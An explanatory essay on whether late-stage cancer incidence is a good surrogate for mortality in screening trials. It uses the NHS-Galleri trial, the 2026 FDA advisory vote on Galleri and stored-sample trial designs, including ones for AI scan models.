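A surrogate is an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one they care about, usually because it arrives sooner. One argument for using a surrogate in cancer screening is that a trial needs many deaths to detect a fall in mortality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall, a trial with two equal groups needs about 630 deaths from the disease (4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)²). Each year, 0.04% of Americans over 50 develop pancreatic cancer, so a trial in that population would have to follow about 175,000 people for ten years, even if everyone who developed the cancer died within that time.

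If regulators and health services required mortality data for every version of a model, they would always be judging software no longer in use, and patients who might have benefited in the meantime would go without it. Sasieni and colleagues chose late-stage incidence for this reason, and the NHS-Galleri trial produced a result about four years after the last participant joined.

The argument against surrogates is that a shift in stage does not always save lives. In the large British trial of ovarian cancer screening, women offered annual blood tests had fewer stage IV cancers than the control group, but not significantly fewer deaths from ovarian cancer. A tumour found at stage III may already have spread undetected by scans, leaving the patient with prospects no better than at stage IV. Suppose 40% of stage III patients and 10% of stage IV patients survive. Moving the 53 patients in NHS-Galleri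 from stage IV to stage III would save about 16 lives if they did as well as other stage III patients, and none if undetected spread kept their survival at the stage IV rate. Sasieni and colleagues accept that late-stage incidence may be a better surrogate for some cancers than for others.

In September 2026, an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously that Galleri is safe, six to four that it is effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks (Mogensen, *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*). The panel objected to the words "early detection" because it thought Grail, the test's maker, had not shown that the test achieved it. The FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit when deciding on approval (The Cancer Letter, *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval*, 2026). The conclusion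 of an editorial published with the trial was an unambiguous "no" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (Levin-Scherz, *Grail multicancer early detection test*, 2026).

The panel and the editorial addressed different questions. A test can detect cancer accurately enough to go on sale before anyone knows whether a health service should offer it to millions of healthy people. Late-stage incidence is a good basis for deciding whether to continue a research programme, and a fall in it might justify limited use where the follow-up tests are safe. But it is a weak basis for screening a whole population, because even a small rate of harm would affect many people.

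Stored samples could provide better evidence sooner. Neal and colleagues suggest testing the control group's stored blood to identify people who would have tested positive but never received a result. Researchers could compare their diagnosis dates with those of people in the other group who tested positive at the start. The difference would estimate lead time without assumptions about sojourn times. Comparing deaths only among these test-positive people would also require far fewer participants, because it would exclude everyone whose care the test could not have changed.

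A trial of AI on scans could do the same by saving the control group's images and running the model on them afterwards. It could also run each new version of the model on the images from both groups. If the new version flagged the same patients who had benefited from earlier diagnosis, much of the old evidence would still apply. If it mainly flagged additional tumours too small for any follow-up test to confirm, its developers would need a new trial.
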